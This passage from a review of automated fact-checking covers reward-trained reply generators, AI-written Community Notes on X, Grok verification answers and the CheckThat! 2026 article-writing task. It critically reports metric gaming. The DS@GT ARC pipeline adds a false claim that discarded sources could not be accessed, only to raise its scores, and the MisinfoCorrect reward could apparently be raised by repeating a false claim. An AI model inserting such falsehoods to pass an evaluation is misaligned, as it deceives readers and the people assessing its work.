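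Teams with higher main scores, which count correct labels with adequate evidence, did not always write better justifications. HUMANE and the runner-up had similar main scores, 0.546 and 0.537, but their justifications scored 0.56 and 0.43. Another team, REVEAL, doubled the baseline's main score, yet its justifications were no better than the baseline's. The justification score did not count towards the ranking, so teams had little reason to improve it. It may also be unreliable, as the organisers did not check it against human ratings. They did check the automatic evidence score, which correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how much the retrieved evidence covered (0.31, against 0.50 between the raters themselves).

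### When the evidence is missing or conflicting

Documents published before a rumour starts can't deny it. When someone claimed that a Harvard study had linked "Peppa Pig" to autism, a fact-checker had to look for the study and find nothing. Fact-checkers also create evidence by asking people. Mariano interviewed scientists about the oil spill, and Full Fact asked the Ministry of Justice which offenders a proposal on prison sentences would cover. Fact-checkers had consulted experts for 37.6 per cent of the newer AVeriTeC test claims. Such answers often first become public in the fact-check, so a system that searches earlier documents can't find them.

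If the collection includes a finished fact-check of the claim, the system can copy its conclusion. Glockner and colleagues, whose 2022 work Pavlíček and colleagues discuss, argued that realistic evidence must be sufficient without leaking the fact-check. They found leaked evidence for most of the false claims in one dataset built from the web. The documents that the AVeriTeC organisers supplied in 2024 also included human-written fact-checks of some claims. The organisers later removed these fact-checks, and in 2026 they excluded fact-checking websites from the start.

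Even with the fact-checks removed, systems still benefit from the fact-checker's work. The silver collection contains sources that a professional selected after working out what mattered. The AVeriTeC organisers built their collections using search queries based on the annotators' questions and answers, and added the annotators' sources. These collections are therefore easier to search than the open web, where the decisive document may not exist.

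Systems handle insufficient evidence badly. In the 2024 task, people labelled the evidence that systems had retrieved. When they judged it insufficient, the systems had given the same label only 22 per cent of the time, answering "refuted" in 60 per cent of cases and "supported" in 12 per cent. Guessing "refuted" helps systems' scores because about two-thirds of the claims are false, and one team barred its system from using the two rarer labels. The main score for claims with too little evidence averaged 0.06 across teams. In 2026 the winner scored zero on such claims and the baseline did best with 0.19, although the test included only about 21 of them.

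A system may answer "not enough evidence" because no evidence exists, because its search missed the evidence, or because it found the evidence but still withheld a label, after the model abstained or an automatic rule overturned its answer. The third cause accounted for nearly all the wrongly withheld labels in Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections. The label alone doesn't show which cause applies, so a useful verdict also gives the facts the system found, names the missing link and states where the system looked. For the Acme claim, it might read: "Acme's founder, Mira, was born in Alder, but none of the documents searched gives the country Alder is in." A reader can then settle the claim by finding Alder on a map.

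A verdict also has to distinguish "there is no evidence that" from "there is evidence that it is not so". Russo and colleagues' fine-tuned models used both wordings for the claim that face masks lower oxygen levels in the body. They answered a neutral version by saying that the evidence suggests masks do not cause low oxygen levels. They answered a version that expressed fear by saying that there was no evidence that masks do, and that many fact-checkers had debunked the claim. The first answer implies that someone has tested the claim. "No evidence" would be true even if nobody had tested it, and the second answer doesn't explain what the fact-checkers based their conclusion on.

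When sources conflict, a verdict should attribute each position and, if one deserves more weight, explain why. One training example in *Face the Facts!* concerns the death of President Magufuli of Tanzania. The source passage reports that his successor attributed the death to heart disease, that opposition leaders suspected Covid-19, and that their suspicion had been discredited. The verdict the model learns to imitate states only that he died of a heart condition. This verdict may well be right, but it teaches the model to leave out the disagreement.

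Some conflicts disappear once the verdict specifies what each source measured. An AVeriTeC claim from November 2020 was that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators labelled it "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Their answers put total emissions at 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, a fall of 12 per cent, followed by an estimated rise of 3.4 per cent in 2018. A good verdict would report both changes and explain that the fall is in total greenhouse gas emissions, while the rise is in carbon dioxide.

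## Replies and notes for social media

On a fact-checking site, the verdict appears above a full article, and readers have usually gone looking for a fact-check. On social media, it appears beneath the claim, often as a reply to the person who posted it, and strangers read both. The verdict has to be short. On X, formerly Twitter, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to one another's posts, and each note must link to a source and be no longer than 280 characters. Verdicts also have to appear quickly, but Community Notes have historically appeared only after about 80 per cent of a post's likes, replies and other engagement had already occurred, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

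Tone also matters more on social media. A rude answer can start an argument, and a bare statistic may seem heartless beneath a post about a death in the family. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) cites research in which ordinary users wrote 96 per cent of the replies that countered misinformation on Twitter. Two out of three replies were rude and gave no fact-checking evidence.

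### Rewarding a polite reply

He and colleagues wanted a model that could draft better replies for these users to post. They collected 754 real replies to false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. Of these, 38 per cent were rude, 76 per cent gave no evidence and 22 per cent did not explicitly reject the claim. When one post called the vaccine gene therapy, somebody answered, "You are born to speak nothing but lies." A model trained only on such replies would learn to write similar ones, so the researchers also had 17 students write 591 polite, reasoned replies. The student who answered the gene therapy post explained that the vaccine uses mRNA to generate a spike protein.

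The resulting system, MisinfoCorrect, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each text the model writes and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score, or reward r, is a weighted sum:

r = α × politeness + β × refutation + γ × evidence + θ × fluency + λ × relevance

For a post m and a reply c, training reduces this loss:

L = −r × ln P(c | m)

A reply with twice the reward therefore has twice the influence on the model. Three classifiers trained on labelled replies score politeness, refutation and evidence. The fluency score depends on the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to the reply, and the relevance score depends on how similar the reply is to the post.

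No part of the reward depends on whether the reply is true. The classifier labels sentences as evidence if they look like support for the refutation, without checking whether they are accurate. A reply can probably also raise its relevance score by repeating the false claim.

The rewards conflicted. Rewarding only politeness raised the politeness score from 0.87 to 0.95 but lowered the refutation score from 0.83 to 0.72. Rewarding only refutation raised refutation to 0.97 but lowered politeness to 0.79. With all the rewards together, politeness scored 0.91 and refutation 0.93. The same classifiers produced both the rewards and these scores, so the scores mainly show that the training worked as designed.

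In a more independent test, human judges compared pairs of replies, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which two judges agreed. The judges preferred MisinfoCorrect's replies to real users' replies in 76 per cent of 46 cases. They saw much less difference between MisinfoCorrect and DialoGPT, a conversation model trained on the same examples without the rewards. Of 41 cases, they preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 and DialoGPT in 11, and 15 were ties. Most of the improvement over real replies may therefore have come from the better training examples.

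### Emotional posts and sympathetic verdicts

MisinfoCorrect takes its facts from whatever the model has learned. Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation*, started instead from verdicts that professionals had already written and changed mainly the style. Their dataset, VerMouth, is based on the 1,838 Full Fact items and later supplied the informal and emotional claims for the retrieval tests in *Face the Facts!*. An instruction-following language model did the drafting:

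1. It rewrote each claim as a post by an ordinary person.
2. It wrote further versions by someone who felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, with an instruction to make them personal.
3. Once people had corrected these posts, it rephrased Full Fact's verdict as a polite, empathetic and apolitical reply to each one.

One claim was that vaccine manufacturers have no liability. Full Fact's verdict was that they are immune to some civil liability but not all. In the emotional version of the claim, the writer has lost a loved one to vaccine complications and is furious. The reply offers sympathy, gives Full Fact's finding and adds that the government has a compensation programme, which was not in the original verdict.

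Two annotators edited the drafts, following one set of rules for claims and another for verdicts. They could leave invented details in the claims, because false posts often contain them. For example, "almost 300 people under 18" had become "291 young people", which makes the writer seem well informed. In the verdicts, they removed unsupported arguments, political calls to action and stock phrases such as "I understand your concern about", and restored any missing facts the argument needed. They also corrected or discarded posts whose emotion made no sense, such as happiness that vaccines were killing people. The happiness category lost the most items, 311 of 1,838.

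The researchers measured the editing with an edit rate, roughly the share of a text that the editor had to change. Above 0.4, editing takes about as much effort as writing from scratch. The rate was 0.03 for informal claims and 0.06 for emotional ones, but 0.28 and 0.32 for the matching verdicts. The model could write a convincing false post with almost no editing, but its replies needed substantial correction even though it had a professional verdict to copy from. The stricter rules for verdicts explain part of the difference.

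The finished dataset has 11,990 pairs of claims and verdicts. Verdicts average 34 words in Full Fact's version, 51 in the informal version and 58 in the emotional one.

Russo and colleagues then fine-tuned three copies of the summarisation model Pegasus, one on each style, to write verdicts from a claim and its fact-checking article. For 60 claims in each style, three people ranked the three models' verdicts by how well they would counter a social media post, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed.

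| Training verdicts | ROUGE-1, neutral claims | ROUGE-1, informal claims | ROUGE-1, emotional claims | Rank, neutral claims | Rank, informal claims | Rank, emotional claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's own | 28.2 | 24.4 | 23.3 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Informal | 26.0 | 33.7 | 32.3 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Emotional | 24.6 | 32.6 | 33.7 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

The rankings only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that people widely prefer social verdicts for social media claims. Judges ranked the informal and emotional models above the Full Fact model by 0.11 and 0.16 of a rank on informal claims, and by 0.25 and 0.20 on emotional claims. Their preference for plain verdicts on plain claims was stronger, at 0.35 of a rank or more.

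In interviews, the judges said they liked some empathy but disliked too much of it. They also disliked long replies and replies full of figures. They were assessing replies to someone else's post, so their rankings don't show how the post's author would react.

### How a Community Note gets published

Community Notes puts such corrections in front of the public. X started it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers, called contributors, write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X does not simply average these ratings. It estimates the rating that contributor u gives to note n as:

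r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the contributor is, i_n is the note's helpfulness score, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the contributor and the note. In practice, f_u closely follows political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

Suppose that μ is 0.5 and all the contributors are equally generous. Nine on the left, with f_u = −1, rate a note 1, and one on the right, with f_u = 1, rates it 0. The average rating is 0.9, but the formula fits these ratings exactly with f_n = −0.5 and i_n = 0, so support from one side alone does not raise the note's score. If all ten had rated it 1, its score would be 0.5.

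A note becomes visible to everyone when its score passes a threshold. The calculation pulls every score towards zero, and a handful of ratings isn't enough to overcome this, so good notes often stay hidden for lack of raters. *Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91 per cent of the posts for which someone has proposed one.

### Notes written by AI

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, describe how it admits them in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI writer first submits 50 test notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, at least 98 per cent must pass a classifier for abuse, and enough of them must score well with a model that predicts whether contributors will find a note relevant and free of opinion. After that, the writer's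 daily limit depends on its record. If 10 per cent more of its notes are rated helpful than not helpful, it can submit 50 a day, and at 20 per cent it can submit 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated, and human ratings still decide which ones appear.

AI writers spread quickly on X's Community Notes. By November 2025, one was the top contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes (Indicator, *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*).

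The largest writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the Community Notes team. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those rated helpful. It drafts several notes with two versions of Grok, the AI model built into X, and other models reject drafts that contributors seem unlikely to accept. After a note goes up, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

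Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people, so AI writers had mostly added coverage. When the Community Writer and another writer both covered a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60 per cent of the time.

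### Machine notes against human notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, it worked through these steps:

1. It gathered the post's text, images, video thumbnails and any post it quoted or answered.
2. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum and to look at how readers had reacted, which can reveal a joke.
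3. GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It declined 29.0 per cent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence.
4. GPT-5-mini wrote the note.
5. Automatic checks tested the links, the length and the predicted reaction of contributors.

The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared them with the 1,332 notes people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. Only 814 of the posts had notes from both the system and people.

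| Measure | Machine notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes that reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average share of "helpful" ratings, left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Average share of "helpful" ratings, neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Average share of "helpful" ratings, right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |

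Contributors rated the machine notes more highly than human ones, but fewer of the machine notes appeared publicly, probably because of timing. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring method favours notes with many ratings.

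Li and Bakker tried to remove this advantage in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings with a statistical model that allowed for differences between contributors and between notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate of the machine notes' advantage with a contributor of viewpoint f is:

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage of machine notes is about 0.10 among neutral contributors and moderately left-leaning ones (−0.5), but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones (+0.5). The advantage among neutral contributors fell to 0.066 when the researchers allowed for differences between posts instead of between notes.

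They also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged the notes being compared. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. Machine notes had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The shares of notes that would have become visible, 2.4 per cent for machine notes and 1.9 per cent for human notes, did not differ significantly.

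Other checks were less favourable to the machine notes. Among notes written within an hour of each other, 21.6 per cent of machine notes and 22.8 per cent of human notes became visible. When every post counted equally, the machine note had the higher score in 46.4 per cent of comparisons. Together, the results suggest that machine notes were about as good as human ones and that contributors rejected them less often.

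Contributors can also tag a note with reasons for their rating. They credited machine notes with good sources more often than human notes (58 against 51 per cent) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15 against 22 per cent). The machine notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often as the human ones, and posts on X about a quarter as often. They were also longer (36 words against 27) and harder to read. Their advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

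The main weakness of the machine notes was unnecessary correction. In 37 per cent of the ratings that found fault with a machine note, the rater said the note was not needed, compared with 26 per cent for human notes. The system had often taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally, even though it searched for readers' reactions.

Helpfulness ratings do not measure whether a note changes anyone's beliefs. A contributor who rates a note as helpful thinks it is useful, but may have already known that the post was false. The ratings also come from volunteers, and most people who see a published note never rate it. The Community Writer learns from notes that contributors found helpful, so its training makes it better at writing notes they approve of, which may or may not make it better at correcting false beliefs.

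### Revising a note after feedback

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes produced by 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

About 40 per cent of the suggestions disputed a claim, 21 per cent concerned whether the post needed a note at all, and 16 per cent asked for more context. Nearly half gave no link or checkable statement. Grok adopted 38 per cent of the criticisms of sources and 31 per cent of the editorial suggestions, but only 1 per cent of the value judgements. Another 5 per cent of suggestions objected to using AI for notes, and Grok adopted few of these.

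Final versions scored higher for helpfulness than first drafts, and notes with more versions improved more. Part of this rise may be chance, because X replaces badly rated notes more readily and a score that is low by bad luck is likely to be followed by a higher one. The researchers looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Improvements were larger when suggestions disputed a claim and smaller when they came from contributors with extreme viewpoints. Suggestions with links or checkable statements did no better than the rest.

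1.8 per cent of collaborative notes became visible, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, the minimum for a score, and only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version returned for the second. Revision may therefore improve the text while making it harder to collect the ratings needed to publish it. But 76.5 per cent of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so those posts may also have been harder to address or less popular.

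### Asking Grok in public

Anyone on X can also tag Grok in a reply and ask "is this true?". Grok answers in the same thread without waiting for ratings. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests and answers from March to May 2025. About 18 per cent of the requests asked for verification and 37 per cent for other information. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so it served mainly the person who asked.

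Of 69,157 posts that people asked about, 4.9 per cent had a Community Note of any kind. Among posts that people asked to have verified, 10.0 per cent had a note and 2.2 per cent had one that contributors rated helpful. The number of requests about a post did not predict whether it would get a helpful note.

Grok took a median of under three minutes to answer, but people typically asked it to verify a post about six hours after the post appeared. Its answers still came about 15 hours earlier than the first helpful note usually appeared.

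In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied a later sample of 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. By then the median answer took 59 seconds. Only 30 per cent of the answers named a source or gave a link, 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10 per cent gave no support. Of the 29,294 posts left after the researchers excluded deleted posts and replies, 3.3 per cent displayed a Community Note.

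### When the claim is true

Of the 19,042 posts in this sample that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4 per cent true. People seem to doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, at least when they ask Grok. The figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, which often differ from those of professional fact-checkers. Perplexity, another AI system, agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones.

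Readers who doubt a post on X rarely see a note that settles the doubt. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes classifying posts in the sample as "not misleading". Other contributors rated these notes helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (61 per cent against 50 per cent). None of the "not misleading" notes appeared publicly, because X's scoring code bars them from display.

Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either. Wack and Warren found that 8 per cent of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The share fell from 13 per cent in 2015–2018 to 5 per cent in 2022–2024. Fact-checkers tend to choose suspicious claims to check. At Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, 74 per cent of the verdicts were "true".

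The shortage also affects automated verdict production, because models learn from these archives. A verdict on a false claim can identify the error, as Full Fact's did for the vaccine figures, but a verdict on a true claim has to explain what supports the claim and why someone might reasonably have doubted it. Models have few examples of verdicts on true claims, and the EuroVerdict dataset has none.

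## Generating a full fact-checking article

Community Notes have to be short, but professional fact-checkers usually publish articles of hundreds or thousands of words. In the longest form of verdict production, a system writes such an article. It receives a claim, the veracity label that a professional gave it and the documents the professional consulted, so it doesn't have to search for evidence or choose the label. It returns an article with citations. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that writing the article still takes people a long time, because they have to combine many sources, write a readable draft and revise it repeatedly.

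### What fact-checkers want from an article

Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, began by interviewing experts from leading fact-checking organisations. According to MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* (2026), an account from the Abu Dhabi university where Sahnan is a doctoral student, the experts wanted an article to:

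- explain the claim accurately;
- describe where the claim came from;
- show how the evidence bears on the claim;
- have a sound structure and a clear style;
- explain why the claim was worth checking.

A short verdict has room for only some of this.

The researchers then built QRAFT, which divides the writing among three language-model agents and gives them the experts' preferences as instructions. A planner extracts the relevant facts from the documents and drafts an outline. A writer turns the outline into an article. An editor then questions the writer about the draft, and the two use this exchange to list edits and revise the text. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024.

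QRAFT did better on automatic measures than Storm, another agent system for long texts, and better than GPT-4o-mini writing the whole article in one pass. It scored highest for factual accuracy and invented the fewest citations. It also cited more than 90 per cent of the available evidence, compared with about 30 per cent for the one-pass articles.

Professional fact-checkers then compared articles by the three systems with human-written ones on 12 claims about climate change, without knowing who or what had written each. They ranked the articles by how close they were to publishable. The human articles came first and QRAFT's second, but the fact-checkers said QRAFT's would need substantial editing.

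Some drafts contained details irrelevant to the claim. Others gave relevant facts without explaining how they affected the claim's truth. For example, an article on the oil-spill claim might report how small the Massachusetts spill was but leave out the scientists' point about harm, so a reader could take the figure as support for Johnson.

The test covered only twelve claims on one subject, and newer models might do better. Still, the reviewers' complaints help explain why QRAFT scored higher on the automatic measures than with the experts. Sahnan's own explanation is that these measures check whether an article's information matches a reference text, while people may be looking for other things.

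### The CheckThat! 2026 task

Task 3 of the CheckThat! Lab is a competition in writing fact-checking articles. One example on its *Generating Full Fact-Checking Articles* page is the claim that OpIndia, an Indian news site, said Greta Thunberg's real name was Ghazala Bhat. The fact-checking site Alt News labelled the claim false because the OpIndia screenshot was fake. The evidence consists of links to three tweets and a Facebook search page. A system could easily write about Thunberg's name by mistake, when the claim is about what OpIndia published.

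The test set has 1,158 claims. Most come from ExClaim, the benchmark built for JustiLM, and the rest come from a collection of Snopes fact-checks used in the QRAFT study. Claims come with 7.8 documents on average, and the professional articles average 2,105 words.

The score consists of four measures, each between 0 and 1. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) and *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) explain how the scoring program calculates them.

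Entailment compares the generated article with the professional one. The program cuts both into chunks of three sentences, and a language model estimates the probability that one chunk follows from another. If the generated article has chunks g₁ to g_m, the professional article has chunks r₁ to r_n, and e is the model's estimate for a pair, the score is:

E = ½ × [(1/m) Σ_i max_j e(g_i, r_j) + (1/n) Σ_j max_i e(r_j, g_i)]

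Adding material that the professional left out lowers the average over the generated chunks, and omitting material that the professional included lowers the average over the reference chunks. If a generated article has 6 chunks that perfectly match 6 of the professional article's 30 chunks, and nothing else matches, the two averages are 1 and 0.2, and the score is their mean, 0.6.

Citation recall is the share of cited sentences that their sources support. Citation precision counts a supported sentence only if it needs every source it cites, so a sentence with one source gets the same result on both measures. The judge is Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a very small model.

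Evidence coverage is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites at least once. The organisers say it measures evidence "correctly cited", but the scoring program counts a citation whether or not the document supports the sentence that cites it.

The final score is the plain average of the four. The organisers' baseline is GPT-5-mini with a single prompt containing the claim, the claimant, the label and up to 4,000 characters from each document. The table gives the scores of five teams and the baseline. UTS is the team of Galat and Rizoiu, and SourceMinds is the team of Hasan and colleagues.

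| Rank | Team | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Evidence coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| 2 | UTS | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| 3 | DS@GT ARC | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| 5 | UCPH RMT | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| 8 | SourceMinds | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
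| – | Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

DS@GT ARC reports that nine teams took part, but Galat and Rizoiu reproduce a leaderboard that lists eleven, ten of which beat the baseline.

### One system step by step

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology that works in four stages:

1. **Evidence cleaning.** A program discards documents shorter than the claim, and documents whose cosine similarity to the claim is below 0.25, which it assumes are menus or cookie notices. It strips web code and repeated sentences from the rest.
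2. **Retrieval and clustering.** The program groups documents about the same point. From each group it takes the sentence closest to the claim in every document, and then adds the next closest sentences, usually up to a total of ten. The grouping only helps to choose sentences, which the language model then sees listed by source.
3. **Generation.** Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters receives the claim, the claimant, the label and the selected sentences, and writes an article of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers call this "verdict anchoring", because the model writes towards a conclusion it already knows.
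4. **Citation repair.** Fixed rules correct misplaced brackets and replace file names with web addresses. If the article mentions a document without citing it, the rules add a citation at the end.

The repair stage also adds a sentence citing all the documents discarded in the first stage. It begins "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed". This is untrue for many of the documents, which the program had read and classified as irrelevant. The model that wrote the article was never given them. The researchers acknowledge that they added the sentence to raise the automatic scores. In a published article, it would mislead readers about how the fact-checker had reached the conclusion.

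### Why citations improved and entailment did not

DS@GT ARC scored 0.428 against the baseline's 0.272, and evidence coverage accounts for 92 per cent of the difference. Its citation precision and recall were only slightly higher than the baseline's, and its entailment score was slightly lower.

Anchoring made a larger difference in the team's own tests on 200 claims, where it raised citation precision from 0.051 to 0.210 and recall from 0.138 to 0.304 compared with a plain prompt. Entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. The researchers suggest that a model matches sentences to sources better when it doesn't have to work out the conclusion, but they did not test this. Anchoring can't explain the team's lead over the baseline, because GPT-5-mini received the label too.

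To score well on entailment, a generated article must reproduce much of what the professional wrote, but a label gives the model only the conclusion. Some of the professional's argument may rest on interviews missing from the supplied documents. Citation repair can't add the missing reasoning or interviews because it changes only the references. Length probably matters too. A 1,024-token article has roughly 750 words, about a third of the professional average, so many reference chunks have no matching text.

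SourceMinds shows the same pattern more strongly. Its planner, running on a 32-billion-parameter model, lists three to six points with quotations from the evidence, and a writer turns them into an article. A checking program then adds missing citations and removes redundant ones. The system's citation scores were well above the baseline's, but its entailment score was lower, at 0.245. Hasan and colleagues conclude that their articles support individual sentences but don't reconstruct the argument that leads to the label. The 450-word limit on the articles probably also lowered the entailment score.

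If the evidence conflicts with the label, SourceMinds is instructed to explain the conflict instead of defending the label. DS@GT ARC's model writes to support the label it receives, so a professional's mistake in the label would probably carry over into the article. This difference would matter in practice, although no measure directly rewards explaining the conflict.

A higher entailment score doesn't necessarily mean a better argument, as the UTS system shows. Its articles have an opening sentence, one sentence for each document and a conclusion. The sentence for each document is a line copied from it, with "According to" and the name of the website added. The system's only language model is the same small Llama model that the organisers use as a judge, and it checks whether the copied line is likely to pass. These templated articles scored 0.341 for entailment, higher than the articles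 by GPT-5-mini. When Galat and Rizoiu had a model with 8 billion parameters write the whole article, the overall score fell by 0.026 in a test on 29 claims.

Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their templates don't produce the fluent prose that journalism needs. They also found that adding the name of the fact-checking organisation to each cited sentence lowered the citation scores. The judge rejected such sentences because a cited source, such as a government report, doesn't show who later reviewed the claim. Human writers can move between their sources and their own reasoning, but this scoring method favours sentences that stay close to a single source.

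The winning team, Outsider, cited only 56 per cent of the documents, but the judge accepted 67 per cent of its cited sentences. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that Outsider's system leaves out citations the judge would probably reject. They had not tested this idea on their own system, which cites every document.

### What newsrooms do with drafts

The fact-checkers in the QRAFT study said that reviewing an AI draft would take nearly as long as writing an article from scratch, because they would have to check every argument against its sources. If two-thirds of a draft's 20 cited sentences are sound, an editor still has to check all 20 to find the roughly seven that are not. The fact-checkers did find the drafts useful for ideas about structure.

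Another limit is that much of the work comes before the writing. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reports that Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, reviewed the charity's past fact-checks and found that the vast majority involved "brand new information", which staff had obtained by consulting experts and comparing sources. CheckThat! gives systems the documents that this work produced, so even a system that wrote perfect articles would save fact-checkers only the writing time.

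Newsrooms have mostly adopted AI for tasks other than writing full articles. In a 2023 survey of 137 fact-checking organisations, also reported by Poynter, more than half used generative AI to support early research. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) describes the growing use of generative AI in verification. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry*, fact-checkers use AI mainly to speed up research, translation and content production. Content production may include drafting, but it can also mean turning a finished article into a video.

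According to the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), the share of its member outlets using AI rose from 34 per cent in 2023 to 81 per cent in 2025. Sixty per cent used it to transcribe or summarise meetings, but only 12 per cent used it to edit stories and 3 per cent to write them. These outlets do all kinds of journalism, so the figures for fact-checkers may differ.

Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that the charity's staff write every check themselves. They ask language models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, but never whether a claim is true. The International Fact-Checking Network reports that the charity offered its software to American newsrooms for tracking harmful claims before the 2026 midterm elections. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* notes that Snopes has gone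 further and tested language models on political fact-checking itself, but that is different from publishing articles that a model has drafted.

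## How written verdicts are scored

Many different texts can be good verdicts on the same claim, so researchers score verdicts indirectly. Some measures compare the verdict with a professional's text, the evidence or the claim. Others have a person or machine rate the verdict or use it to make a judgement.

### Shared words

ROUGE scores a verdict by the words it shares with a human-written reference. If the verdict has a words, the reference has b words and they share m, the F1 score for ROUGE-1 simplifies to:

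F1 = 2m / (a + b)

Suppose a post claims that the council has cut 400 bus routes, and the human verdict is "The council has cut 40 bus routes, not 400." The table shows how three invented alternatives score against the human verdict.

| Verdict | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not true that the council has cut 400 bus routes. | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Only 40 services ended, a tenth of the number claimed. | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
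| The council has cut 400 bus routes, not 40. | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The first verdict has 12 words and shares eight of them with the nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 16/21. It gives no reason for rejecting the claim. The second gives the right figure but scores lowest because its wording differs from the reference. The third scores highest because it contains exactly the same words as the reference, but their order reverses the facts.

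Russo and colleagues identified the first of these problems in 2023. They argued that a system could get a high ROUGE score without explaining anything, by writing "It is not true that" followed by the claim. They didn't build such a system, but they measured how much of the claim human-written verdicts repeat. In LIAR++, the PolitiFact dataset, the ROUGE-1 recall between claim and verdict was 0.709, so about 71 per cent of the claim's words reappeared in the verdict. Recall fell to 0.394 without the verdict's first sentence but only to 0.702 without its last, so the repetition is mostly at the start. Full Fact's verdicts repeat much less of the claim, with a recall of 0.311 for the whole verdict.

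Copying the claim inflates a score, but probably not enough to make it high on LIAR++, where the average claim has 18 words and the average verdict 114. A system that wrote only "It is not true that" and the claim would match about 13 words of the claim in the reference verdict, plus at most the five words of the opening phrase. Its F1 score would be no more than about 0.26, below the 0.35 that Russo and colleagues got by cutting the article short and using what was left as the verdict. But any system that opens with the claim gets those 13 matches, whatever it writes next.

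### Shared meaning

Some measures compare vectors instead of words, so that a verdict can match the reference without copying it. BERTScore, a widely used example, turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. If the reference has word vectors x₁ to x_b and the verdict has y₁ to y_a, its recall is:

R = (1/b) Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

Precision is calculated the same way in the other direction. The second bus verdict would get some credit for "services" and "ended", which are close in meaning to "routes" and "cut". The third would probably still score very well, since every word in it has a near-identical match in the reference.

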